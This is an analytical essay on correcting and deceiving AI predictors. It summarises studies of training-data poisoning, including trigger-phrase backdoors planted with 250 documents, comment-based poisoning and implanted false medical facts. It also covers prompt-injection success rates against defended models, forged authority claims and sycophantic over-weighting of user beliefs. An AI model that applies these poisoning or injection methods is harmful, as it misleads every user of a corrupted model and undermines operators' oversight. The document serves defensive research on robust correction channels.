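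In nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight given to evidence depended heavily on its form. The models gave a full record of 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they had to estimate the number of heads in the next hundred or the chance of heads on the next toss. They gave a summary of the same tosses the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave both forms the weight of 58 to 67 tosses. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the record.

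Li and colleagues also told six of the models the coin's probability of heads, and attributed the figure to a source that had been right in either 95% or 55% of earlier tasks. A good reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its figure if the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B didn't revise the figure at all, and the other models gave it as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses. Llama did revise the figure when asked about the next toss, so the same model could appear open to correction or not depending on how the question was put.

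An operator who checks only whether the predictor now gives the right answer won't learn how much weight the corrected belief carries. If it carries too little, a few misleading observations can undo it. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers installed a belief by altering internal activations. Sixteen new tosses removed most of it, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Too much weight is also a problem. When the researchers used the prompt to tell the models to assume a certain probability, none of them revised it in answer to the question about a hundred tosses. An operator who phrased a correction that way would have made it permanent, along with any mistake in it.

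### Which errors cost which property

Giving bad sources too much weight makes a predictor easier to deceive. With four equally likely options and a cut-off of 50%, Qwen's average response to a source that guesses would raise the named option from 25% to 83%, so the predictor would adopt it whether or not it was true. Treating hearsay almost as fact has the same effect. Giving good sources too little weight makes the predictor harder to correct, especially when the truth seems unlikely. If a true answer starts at 1%, a source that is right 99% of the time should raise it to 75%. Qwen's average multiplier would raise it to only 43% and Gemma's to 7%, assuming the multipliers still hold at such a low starting point.

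Operators can partly repair such errors by changing the cut-off if the model still ranks its sources correctly. In the example of the four batches, Qwen's multipliers would take the guesser's choice to 83% and the inspector's to 95%. A cut-off of 90% would separate them and restore the full sum of 1.73. Gemma's figures are 62% and 69%, which a cut-off of 65% would separate if every question worked like the average one. But the models' responses varied so widely from question to question that a gap of seven points would often disappear.

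When a model barely distinguishes its sources, as in the experiment with news sites, no cut-off can make it both easy to correct and hard to deceive. It rejects true statements from good sources and accepts false ones from bad sources, and changing the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other. If a model gives its existing beliefs the wrong weight, false ones can be too hard to correct and true ones too easy to overturn. Li and colleagues found both too much weight and too little, sometimes in the same model, so no single adjustment from outside would fix the errors.

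## False statements in the training data

The misleading statements in the experiments above were in prompts, so their effect ended with the conversation. A false statement in the training data changes the model's weights, so it can influence the answers that every user gets. It is also hard to trace, because nobody can easily tell which of the many training documents led the model to a particular answer. The Scientist AI would have the same weakness, since a false record in its dataset can affect every later answer.

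### How much false text it takes

Developers collect much of their text from web pages that strangers can comment on. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training set. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through an openly published process for preparing training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same dataset (0.067%). To reach that 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments.

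A small number of documents can change a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

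This attack trained the models to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally without it. It did not give them a false belief, and the figure of 250 may not carry over to beliefs. The clean text presumably contained nothing about the trigger phrase, so adding more clean text did not contradict the poison. But a false claim about a familiar subject has to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject.

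Graf and colleagues also tested something closer to belief. They trained five small models on text that included short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate was 52.5% without these exchanges. It rose to 63.7% when they made up 0.001% of the training text and to 71.5% at 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase added only about eight points. Ordinary instruction tuning, the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, removed most of the effect, leaving about three points in the largest model and up to seven in the smallest. These were mild preferences between brands, and a specific false fact may be harder to remove.

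In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular training dataset. According to a summary by NYU Langone, the New York medical centre, corrupting 0.001% of the training data made the resulting models significantly more likely to produce harmful medical content. Common medical benchmarks did not reveal which models had been trained on the false data. The team also built a check that compares a model's output with a database of known medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. That figure measures only robustness, and the same check might reject a true correction that the database did not yet contain.

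A handful of false documents may be enough to mislead a chatbot when no other text mentions their subject. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "intriguing and relatively rare", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Such a short delay suggests that the chatbots found the documents by searching the web rather than in training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a statement that the entire paper was made up. A peer-reviewed article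 cited one of them anyway, which gave the chatbots a more respectable source for the false information.

### When the answer recovers and the decisions don't

Operators usually look for a false belief in a model by asking the model about it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how well this works. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on the true capitals. When asked directly to choose between the two cities, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

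The researchers then had the models play a guessing game. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. So the false belief had less influence on decisions than the direct answers suggested. But it caused errors that a search for the false capital would not find. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, mostly because its inconsistent answers led the rule to pick a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one.

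Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game it picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had originally appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. In a related test, training on other text without the false statements did not help, and the number of prompts, out of 165, on which the models gave the false answer rose from 121 to 146.

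The repaired model adopted the correction under the definition of C, because it now gave the true statement a high probability. C covers only that statement, so operators who rely on the predictor's decisions have to test those decisions separately.

A second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires that they had allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 included the number 183, so an operator who searched for that number would have missed the other eight. General tests are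 even less likely to reveal false training data. On MMLU, one model trained on false capitals scored only 0.31 points below an otherwise identical model trained on true ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Correcting a model by training it

Operators can also use training documents to correct a model, since teaching and poisoning are the same mathematical problem. Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply such training changes a model's beliefs, using 24 false claims. They compared their method, which uses 40,000 generated documents for each claim, with two simpler ones. The first was a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model had written for the claim. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights to replace one association with another.

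One of the claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. The researchers gave each model tasks that depended indirectly on the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with the system prompt and models trained on the documents generally used the false temperature. Edited models often reproduced one consequence of the claim but failed to apply it elsewhere. When a second model argued against the claims, the prompted models often gave them up, while those trained on documents mostly defended them and cited supporting details from their training. Longer reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-32B rarely changed its answer even after reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable.

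Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. After the models had trained on the documents, the probes generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe, built to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

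Weaker methods may still be enough to cause harm. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers changed 1.1% of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed about the same. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts. A false answer could harm a patient who asks only one question, even if the belief would fail a deeper test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which researchers trained a model on documents so that it would believe whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the belief still didn't last when a user challenged it over several turns.

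Training on documents therefore gives operators a powerful way to correct a language model, but the method works for false claims as well as true ones. Operators have an advantage because they control the training process. Slocum and colleagues' documents made up half of the text in a separate, final stage of training, whereas a stranger's comments would be a tiny share of a vast dataset. This advantage offers no protection if an attacker gets into that final stage or if the operator is wrong. Deceivers may have an advantage too, because they can choose a lie that fits what the model has already learned. Operators have to correct whatever the model has got wrong, and if true claims follow the same pattern as the false ones did, the corrections that least fit what the model has learned will be the hardest to make last.

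### What attributed records protect against

The Scientist AI would learn from text differently. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualized data partly protects it from poisoning, because it would weigh the possibility that a planted claim is true against other explanations of why somebody made it. Either a real disease or an invented one could explain four documents about bixonimania. An invented disease would fit the joke acknowledgements and the absence of bixonimania from every other medical text, so a good predictor should prefer that explanation.

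The same protection would make synthetic documents almost useless for correcting the predictor. If the contextualizer recorded that one operator's software had written all 40,000 documents, the predictor should give them little more weight than a single statement from that operator. The design would be more robust here, but it would lose the most effective correction method found in experiments on language models.

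The protection also depends on recognising that many documents have a common origin. Suppose ten websites report that a drug is unsafe. Each would do so with probability 0.6 if the report were true and 0.2 if it were false. If the sites are independent, each report multiplies the odds by three, and together they multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Now suppose the predictor allows a 1% chance that somebody is running a campaign and would have placed all ten reports whether or not the drug was safe. The likelihood ratio becomes

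(0.99 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.01) ≈ 1.6.

Assigning even a small probability to coordination makes the ten sites' agreement count for almost nothing as evidence. This is right if there is a campaign, but it also means the predictor learns almost nothing from a true report by ten honest, independent sites. A predictor that put the chance of a campaign at one in a million would instead multiply the odds by about 5,500, and a campaign could easily deceive it.

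Many separate statements can agree because they report the same fact or because one hidden campaign produced them, and a skilled campaign would leave documents as varied as a fact would. The predictor could check each record's source, venue and date for signs of a common author, but those details often come from the document itself and may be false. The bixonimania preprints, for example, listed a lead author and a university that did not exist.

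An accurate web address can still mislead about who wrote a statement. Graf and colleagues point out that current data pipelines mostly evaluate whole pages and do not separate an article from the comments below it. A contextualizer that did the same would attribute a reader's comment to the newspaper that hosted it, and the predictor would then treat the comment as being as reliable as the newspaper.

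It is also unclear how closely the trained network would follow the ideal calculation. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a rare pattern in the data changed a network's response to one phrase without changing its other behaviour. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training distribution, and nobody has yet tested whether attributed records would prevent such attacks.

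### When the record itself is false

This protection depends on the records being true, though the claims inside them can be false. If a forger signs a report with the inspector's name and the contextualizer records that the inspector said batch 12 was clean, the predictor will treat it as certain that she said so. It can still consider that she was lying or mistaken, but not that somebody else wrote the report.

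A false factual observation does more damage. Suppose that batch 12 is contaminated, but the dataset records as a factual observation that it is clean. The odds of contamination are then zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so the predictor would stay wrong however many inspectors reported the contamination. Recording their finding as a second factual observation would make the dataset contradict itself, and a probability conditional on a contradiction is undefined. The operators would have to find the false record, remove it and retrain the predictor.

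Such a record could come from a faulty or tampered instrument, since the design treats direct measurements as factual observations. If somebody warms a freezer sensor by hand, it gives a false temperature without anyone making a statement. The contextualizer could also wrongly label a claim as a factual observation, either by accident or because an attacker disguised the claim as a measurement. If it did this to just one claim in a million, a dataset of ten billion claims would contain 10,000 such errors. Some of the mislabeled claims would happen to be true. Accidental errors would be spread across many subjects, but an attacker who found a reliable way to cause errors could choose the subject.

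Bengio and colleagues accept that the contextualizer may make rare errors, and recommend checking data quality and giving more cautious answers where safety is at stake. They think it would be difficult to construct a dataset that steers the predictor towards a particular result, especially after contextualization, but they don't analyze such attacks. Their accuracy and safety arguments therefore don't show that the predictor would resist a deliberate attack on its training data.

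Designers could reduce the danger by recording fewer claims as certain. Instead of "the freezer was at −20°C", a record could state that a file received on a certain date contained that reading. This would be true even if the sensor was broken or somebody had forged the file, and the predictor would have to infer the real temperature. Suppose a laboratory result recorded in this way is 1,000 times more likely if batch 12 is clean than if it is contaminated. It raises the odds that the batch is clean from 99 to 1 to 99,000 to 1. An equally reliable test that finds contamination would bring them back to 99 to 1, and the inspector's report would then raise the probability of contamination to 48%, as it did at the start. Operators could correct the predictor again, but it would have fewer certain facts to judge its sources against. It could still rely on mathematical proofs and on computations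 that it could have rerun, but these establish very little about drug batches.

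## Giving operators a channel of their own

A false factual observation can keep the predictor wrong until someone removes the record and retrains the predictor, so operators have good reason to restrict who can write one. A privileged channel is a route for corrections that is closed to ordinary users and documents and that the system gives special weight. Each channel is defined by the part of the system it changes and the people who may use it. For example, a company might let its inspectors attach reports to questions about a batch, and let two engineers edit the training data. Both are privileged channels, but an inspector's error might affect one shipping decision, while an engineer's could affect every answer for months.

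### Where a correction can enter

The table lists the places where operators of a system like the Scientist AI could put a correction.

| Where the correction goes | When it takes effect | What it changes | What a false one can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A communication act from a trusted source, added to a query | At once | One answer | Multiply the odds by the source's likelihood ratio |
| An assumption in a query | At once | One answer | Make the predictor reason from a false premise |
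| A forced probability | At once | One answer | Move a belief to any level the sender chooses |
| The code around the predictor | At once | Every answer the code handles | Block or replace any answer |
| A factual observation in the dataset | After the next training run | Every answer that depends on it | Outweigh all later evidence |
| The prior, the other data or the contextualizer | After the next training run | Potentially every answer | Bias many answers in ways that are hard to trace |

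The mildest option is to record the correction as a communication act with a source label showing that it came from an operator. The predictor still computes how much weight to give it. The label helps only if the predictor has learned that statements with this label are usually true, so operators would need to include many earlier examples in the training data, along with measurements that show whether they were true. A false report can then do only limited harm. The inspector whose reports have a likelihood ratio of 90 can raise the probability that batch 12 is contaminated from 1% to 48%, whether she is right or wrong.

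An assumption has no such limit, because the predictor takes a plain statement in the context as true. This is useful for questions such as how many patients would fall ill if batch 12 were contaminated and the company shipped it. But C = 1 and R = 0 for anyone who can write to that part of the query.

Operators can change the scaffold, the code around the predictor, without changing the predictor's beliefs. For example, they could add a rule that withholds every answer about batch 12 until a laboratory has tested the batch. The predictor would still give contamination a probability of 1%, so by the definition of C it would not have adopted the correction, but the company would not ship the batch on the basis of that answer. Bengio and colleagues already give the scaffold a similar rule, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold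 α. An operator can lower α to make the system more cautious, but an intruder can also raise it. Auditors can at least read the code, unlike the weights of a neural network. However, the harm estimate comes from the same predictor. If the predictor wrongly believes that batch 12 is clean, it will also underestimate the harm of shipping the batch, and lowering α may not help.

The remaining channels change what the predictor learns. Operators can't raise the prior for batch 12 alone, because the prior is a distribution over causal models of the whole world, with no separate entry for each statement. They could change which kinds of explanation the prior favours, but that would affect many unrelated answers. A change to the contextualizer can have equally broad effects. If an engineer decides that a certain laboratory's reports count as direct measurements, one line of code makes the predictor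 treat thousands of fallible claims as certain.

### Setting a probability by hand

Sometimes an operator has good grounds for a belief but can't reduce them to a statement that the predictor could condition on. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed this problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), with the example of a person who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away fairly sure that it is green. No sentence captures exactly what the person saw. Jeffrey's solution was to set the new probability of the statement directly and let the other beliefs follow. If x is the statement and q its new probability, the new probability of any other statement y is

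P′(y) = q · P(y | x) + (1 − q) · P(y | not x).

The method is now called Jeffrey conditioning. It assumes that the operator has learned only about x, so the two conditional probabilities on the right stay the same. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which q is 1.

Take the new inspector who reported that batch 12 was contaminated. Her report raised the probability of contamination to only 8.3%, and trust in her fell from 0.8 to 0.07. If the batch is contaminated, the probability that she is a truth-teller is 8/9, and if it is clean, it is zero, because a truth-teller would not have reported contamination. Now an operator sees the early signs of growth on a culture plate and sets the probability of contamination to 90%. Trust in the inspector becomes

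0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8,

which is where it started. The operator has corrected the belief about the batch and also repaired the damage that the inspector's true but surprising report did to her reputation.

The scaffold could give operators such a channel without any change to the predictor, though Bengio and colleagues don't propose this. It would ask each question twice, once with "batch 12 is contaminated" in the context and once with "batch 12 is clean", and average the answers with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The method fails if the dataset already rules out one of the two statements, because the predictor then has no defined answer to the version of the question that includes it.

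Unlike a factual observation, a forced probability can still change with later evidence, as long as it is not exactly 0 or 1. If a full laboratory test then gave a result 1,000 times more likely for a clean batch than for a contaminated one, the probability of contamination would fall from 90% to 0.9%. But a forced probability also overrides whatever came before it. If one operator sets the figure to 90% and another sets it to 10%, the predictor ends at whichever figure was set last.

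Operators could send a likelihood ratio instead. Moving the predictor from 8.3% to 90% requires a ratio of 99, and ratios from different operators give the same result in any order. The same ratio would raise the probability from 1% to only 50% in a predictor that had not heard from the inspector. But the operator has to judge the culture plate separately from everything else. If the operator's confidence already reflects the inspector's report, a ratio, unlike a forced probability, counts that report twice.

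### Corrections that the predictor forgets

The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so a lie that one user types cannot affect the next user's answer. This is an important protection, but it also prevents corrections from carrying over. If an inspector reports the contamination as part of a question at nine o'clock, and the sales department asks about batch 12 at ten, the predictor will again put the probability at 1%.

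Operators can make a lasting change to the predictor itself only at the next training run, and Bengio and colleagues restrict how they may use what they learn before then. Training must ignore what happens after a predictor's release, so operators may not, for example, compare several saved versions of the network and keep the one that made the fewest mistakes in use. They can add their observations to a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary records. The formal model also includes which statements somebody chose to record, so an ideal predictor could account for operators' tendency to add records mostly where they think it has gone wrong.

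Retraining doesn't guarantee the correction will succeed, either. An inspector's report that enters the dataset as a communication act has the same likelihood ratio as it would in a query, so it leaves the probability of contamination at about 48% unless other records support the report.

In the meantime, the scaffold could keep a list of corrections and add the relevant ones to each question. This works only when the software correctly identifies which corrections are relevant. If it finds the inspector's report for 80% of the questions that depend on batch 12, the predictor answers the other 20% without the correction. The list also restores the persistence that the design removed, since a false entry will mislead everyone who asks about that subject. It therefore needs protection from non-operators.

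### What a digital signature proves

The usual way to restrict a channel is authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A digital signature does this with a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with the text of a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If somebody changes one character of the text, the check fails. Without the private key, producing a valid signature should be practically impossible.

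A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the text, so anything else has to be established from other evidence. A thief may have copied the key, an employee with a genuine key may be working for a competitor, or someone may have threatened the signer. An honest signer may also have mixed up two samples. A signature stays valid even after the message has stopped being true, so the signed text should include a date and a batch number.

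A genuine message can also quote a false one. Suppose the inspector forwards a supplier's certificate that batch 12 is clean and signs the whole email. The signature covers the certificate too, although the inspector only passed it on. If the contextualizer attributes everything in a signed email to its signer, the supplier's claim gets as much credence as one the inspector made. The contextualizer should instead record that the inspector forwarded a document in which the supplier made the claim.

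Under the Scientist AI's rules, the outputs of executed computations count as factual observations. Checking a signature is a computation, so the dataset can record as certain that the signature on a given text matches the inspector's public key. The predictor must then infer whether the inspector sent the text and, from that, whether the batch is contaminated. This avoids the problem that arises when the contextualizer records a forged report as the inspector's own words, because the predictor can still conclude that somebody stole the key.

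### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows exactly how much signatures help when some participants are dishonest. It describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave.

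Without signatures, three generals can't manage this if even one is a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, while lieutenant B reports that the commander said "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A receives the same messages in both cases. If B is the traitor, A must attack, because the loyal commander said so. Since A can't tell the cases apart, A must also attack when the commander is the traitor. In that case B is loyal and heard "retreat", so by the same reasoning B must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things. This is another version of the argument from identical inputs. Lamport and colleagues proved that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so it takes at least four generals to cope with one traitor and seven to cope with two.

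If nobody can forge signatures, the loyal generals can agree on a plan no matter how many traitors there are. If B claims that the commander ordered a retreat, A ignores the claim unless B shows the signed order. If B does show it, both lieutenants have two conflicting orders signed by the commander, so they know that the commander is a traitor and follow a rule they agreed on in advance, such as retreating.

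A company could use the same method to keep copies of its corrections on several servers, so that an intruder on one of them couldn't give different versions to different copies of the predictor. But the method only ensures that the servers agree, and they can agree on something false. If the inspector has mixed up two samples, every uncompromised server will hold the same signed statement that batch 12 is clean. Lamport and colleagues recognised that a system also needs good inputs, and suggested using separate sources for important ones, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

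### How developers rank sources

Chatbots already have privileged channels of a kind, because AI companies train them to weight messages according to who sent them. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The highest, "root", contains fixed rules that can come only from the document. Below it, in order, are system messages from OpenAI, messages from developers who build products on the model, messages from users, and guidelines that context is enough to override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone at a higher level grants it.

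OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk, and has added a section instructing models to support human oversight and correction.

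Anthropic ranks its sources more loosely. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators", then users. (Anthropic's operators are the businesses that build products on Claude, whereas here the word means whoever runs the predictor.) Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information rather than commands. If a user's message contains text that supposedly comes from an operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's level of trust, but can be less wary if the text asks Claude to be more cautious. That exception makes sense for instructions but can be a weakness for beliefs, since a competitor who wanted the company to destroy good stock would send a message that seems cautious.

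### Authority and reliability

These hierarchies mainly decide whose instructions a model follows, and the same ranking can be a bad guide to whose statements it should believe. A laboratory report that a tool retrieves has no authority under OpenAI's rules, so if it contains the sentence "ship batch 12 immediately", the model should ignore the command. But if the report records a positive test for contamination, it may be the best evidence available and should often outweigh what a developer believes. The developer has authority because they are responsible for the product, which doesn't make them an expert on drug contamination.

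Instructions and beliefs also combine differently. If two instructions conflict, the predictor can follow the higher-ranking one. But conflicting statements should each shift the odds according to how reliable their source is on that subject, and several modest sources can together outweigh an excellent one. A predictor that always believed its highest-ranking source would ignore the rest of its evidence.

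Some of the published rules concern belief. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that users can change only by an explicit instruction, and in August its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. Anthropic's constitution goes further, saying that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Claude should also match its trust in any channel to the channel's security, and never assume that one is completely secure.

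One example in the newest Model Spec resembles the problem of correction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks for confirmation before paying one with changed bank details. The change may come from the supplier as a true correction or from a fraudster, and the invoice can look the same in both cases. OpenAI wants the agent to get more information from the user before acting. A predictor that only returns probabilities would have to leave that step to its scaffold.

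### When text merely claims authority

A ranking protects a model only if the model can tell each piece of text's true rank. In OpenAI's format, the application labels each message with its sender's role, and the model cannot set these labels itself. But as Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything then goes into the model as one sequence of tokens. The labels are part of that sequence, and nothing forces the network to give them priority. Willison concludes that language models can't reliably judge the importance of instructions by where they came from.

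Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Control Illusion*. They gave six models conflicting instructions from the system and the user, often on matters as simple as formatting, and the models did not consistently follow the system. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion, which a forger can easily copy, influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system or the user.

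Newer models do better, at least with instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the results of OpenAI's October tests of GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, and 97.13% against instructions hidden in outside material. If the second figure is the share of attacks that fail, about one in 35 succeeds. An attacker would then have an even chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts, and about a 95% chance in 100. Real attackers can also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

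These results concern commands, but the models have a different weakness with users' beliefs. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a user's report of a lookup result moved most models nearly as much as the real result. To test whether the models were only trying to please the user, the study told them that an independent grader would judge their answers for accuracy and that the user would never see those answers. The user's false belief still shifted their answers by about as much. This suggests that the models were treating the text as information and giving it too much weight, so a predictor with no wish for approval could have the same fault.

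A predictor would be safer if the scaffold checked the signature and wrote the result in a field that no document could fill in. The predictor would still have to learn to give weight to a verified signature in this field, but almost none to the words "verified signature" inside a document. It could learn the difference from training data with many forged and genuine examples whose outcomes are known. Nobody has yet tested this on contextualized data.

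### What a channel does to the limit

The batch 12 example shows how much a good channel can help. Impostors sent 10% of the messages about that batch, and all of theirs said "contaminated". They could copy the genuine messages exactly, so D was zero and C + R could not exceed 1. Suppose that genuine operators now sign all their messages.

Of 10,000 batches, 100 are contaminated. On average, operators send signed alarms for 85.5 of these, and impostors send unsigned alarms for 10. For the 9,900 clean batches, operators mistakenly send about 178 signed alarms, and impostors send 990 unsigned ones. About 90% of the true alarms are signed, compared with 15% of the false ones, so the difference, D, is about 0.74. If the predictor adopts every signed alarm and no unsigned one, it adopts about 90% of the true alarms (C = 0.90) and rejects about 85% of the false ones (R = 0.85). Before rounding,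 C and R add up to about 1.74, which is their new limit.

The gain shrinks if some impostors have stolen keys. The figures below assume that the predictor knows how common this is and that the operators choose the cut-off accordingly.

| Impostors' messages with a valid signature | Probability of contamination after a signed alarm | Limit on C + R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 1.74 |
| 10% | 24% | 1.67 |
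| 50% | 12% | 1.37 |
| All | 7.6% | 1.00 |

Even in the top row, the limit stays well below 2, mostly because genuine operators send 178 signed alarms by mistake, and no signature scheme can remove those.

An unnoticed key theft is worse than the table suggests. Suppose the cut-off is 20%. Before the company introduced signatures, an impostor's message raised the probability of contamination to only 7.6%, so the predictor never adopted the lie. A thief with an operator's key can now raise it to 32% and succeed every time. R against the thief has therefore fallen from 1 to 0, although it has improved against almost everyone else.

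The number of key holders matters for the same reason. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, a company with 20 keys has an 18% chance of losing at least one, while a company with five has a 5% chance. But five people will notice fewer of the predictor's mistakes than 20 would. People without keys may also know something important. If a nurse without a key sees patients fall ill after receiving batch 12, a predictor that has learned to rely on signatures may give her report too little weight, and C would not measure this error because it counts only corrections from operators.

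The company can limit the damage by giving its most powerful channels to the fewest people. Many inspectors could sign reports that enter as communication acts, but each inspector's key would work only for the batches they inspect. A thief with one of these keys could raise the probability of contamination to at most 32% with a single report. Only a few senior staff could force probabilities, and changes to the training data could require approval from several people.

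Somebody still has to control the training data, the prior and the contextualizer. Bengio and colleagues raise the separate concern that someone might engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself leads to harmful outcomes. The predictor would then report that posterior accurately, and every signature in the dataset could be valid.

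## When the genuine operator is wrong

Authentication does not prevent honest mistakes, such as the 178 false alarms that genuine operators signed in the last example. The more weight the predictor gives to operators, the more harm their mistakes do, so it needs a rule for how far to follow honest operators who may be wrong.

### Deferring completely

The simplest rule is full deference. If the operator's probability for a statement A is x, the predictor adopts x too:

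P(A | the operator's probability for A is x) = x.

The philosopher Haim Gaifman used the word "expert" for a source whose probabilities someone adopts as their own. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, a listener who regards her as an expert does the same. The listener assumes that the forecaster has all the relevant facts and draws the right conclusions from them.

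Either assumption can fail without the other. A drunk forecaster may have all the facts and misread them. A sober one may judge well but not know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. If she gives rain a 5% chance, the listener should not copy that figure, but should adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls a source that deserves this treatment a guru. If P′ stands for the source's probabilities and X for the listener's extra information, then

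P(A | the source's probabilities are P′) = P′(A | X).

Elga thinks people rarely deserve unlimited deference of either kind. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, her listeners should conclude that something was wrong with her.

### A 90% operator and a 95% predictor

Suppose an operator and a predictor each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The operator is right 90% of the time and always claims 90% confidence. The predictor is right 95% of the time and always claims 95%. Their errors are independent, and each wrongly answers yes as often as no. On average, both are right on 855 questions, only the predictor is right on 95, only the operator is right on 45, and both are wrong on 5.

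Under full deference, the predictor copies the operator and gets 900 answers right instead of 950. The operator's confidence is perfectly accurate, but the rule makes the predictor ignore its own evidence.

Treating the operator as a guru avoids this. In a disagreement, the operator's evidence favours one answer by 9 to 1 and the predictor's favours the other by 19 to 1. Someone who had both would give the operator's answer odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. This matches the counts, in which the operator is right in 45 of the 140 disagreements. The operator's objection should therefore lower the predictor's confidence in its own answer from 95% to 68%. The operator's answer never becomes the more probable one, so with a cut-off of 50%, C is 0 and R is 1.

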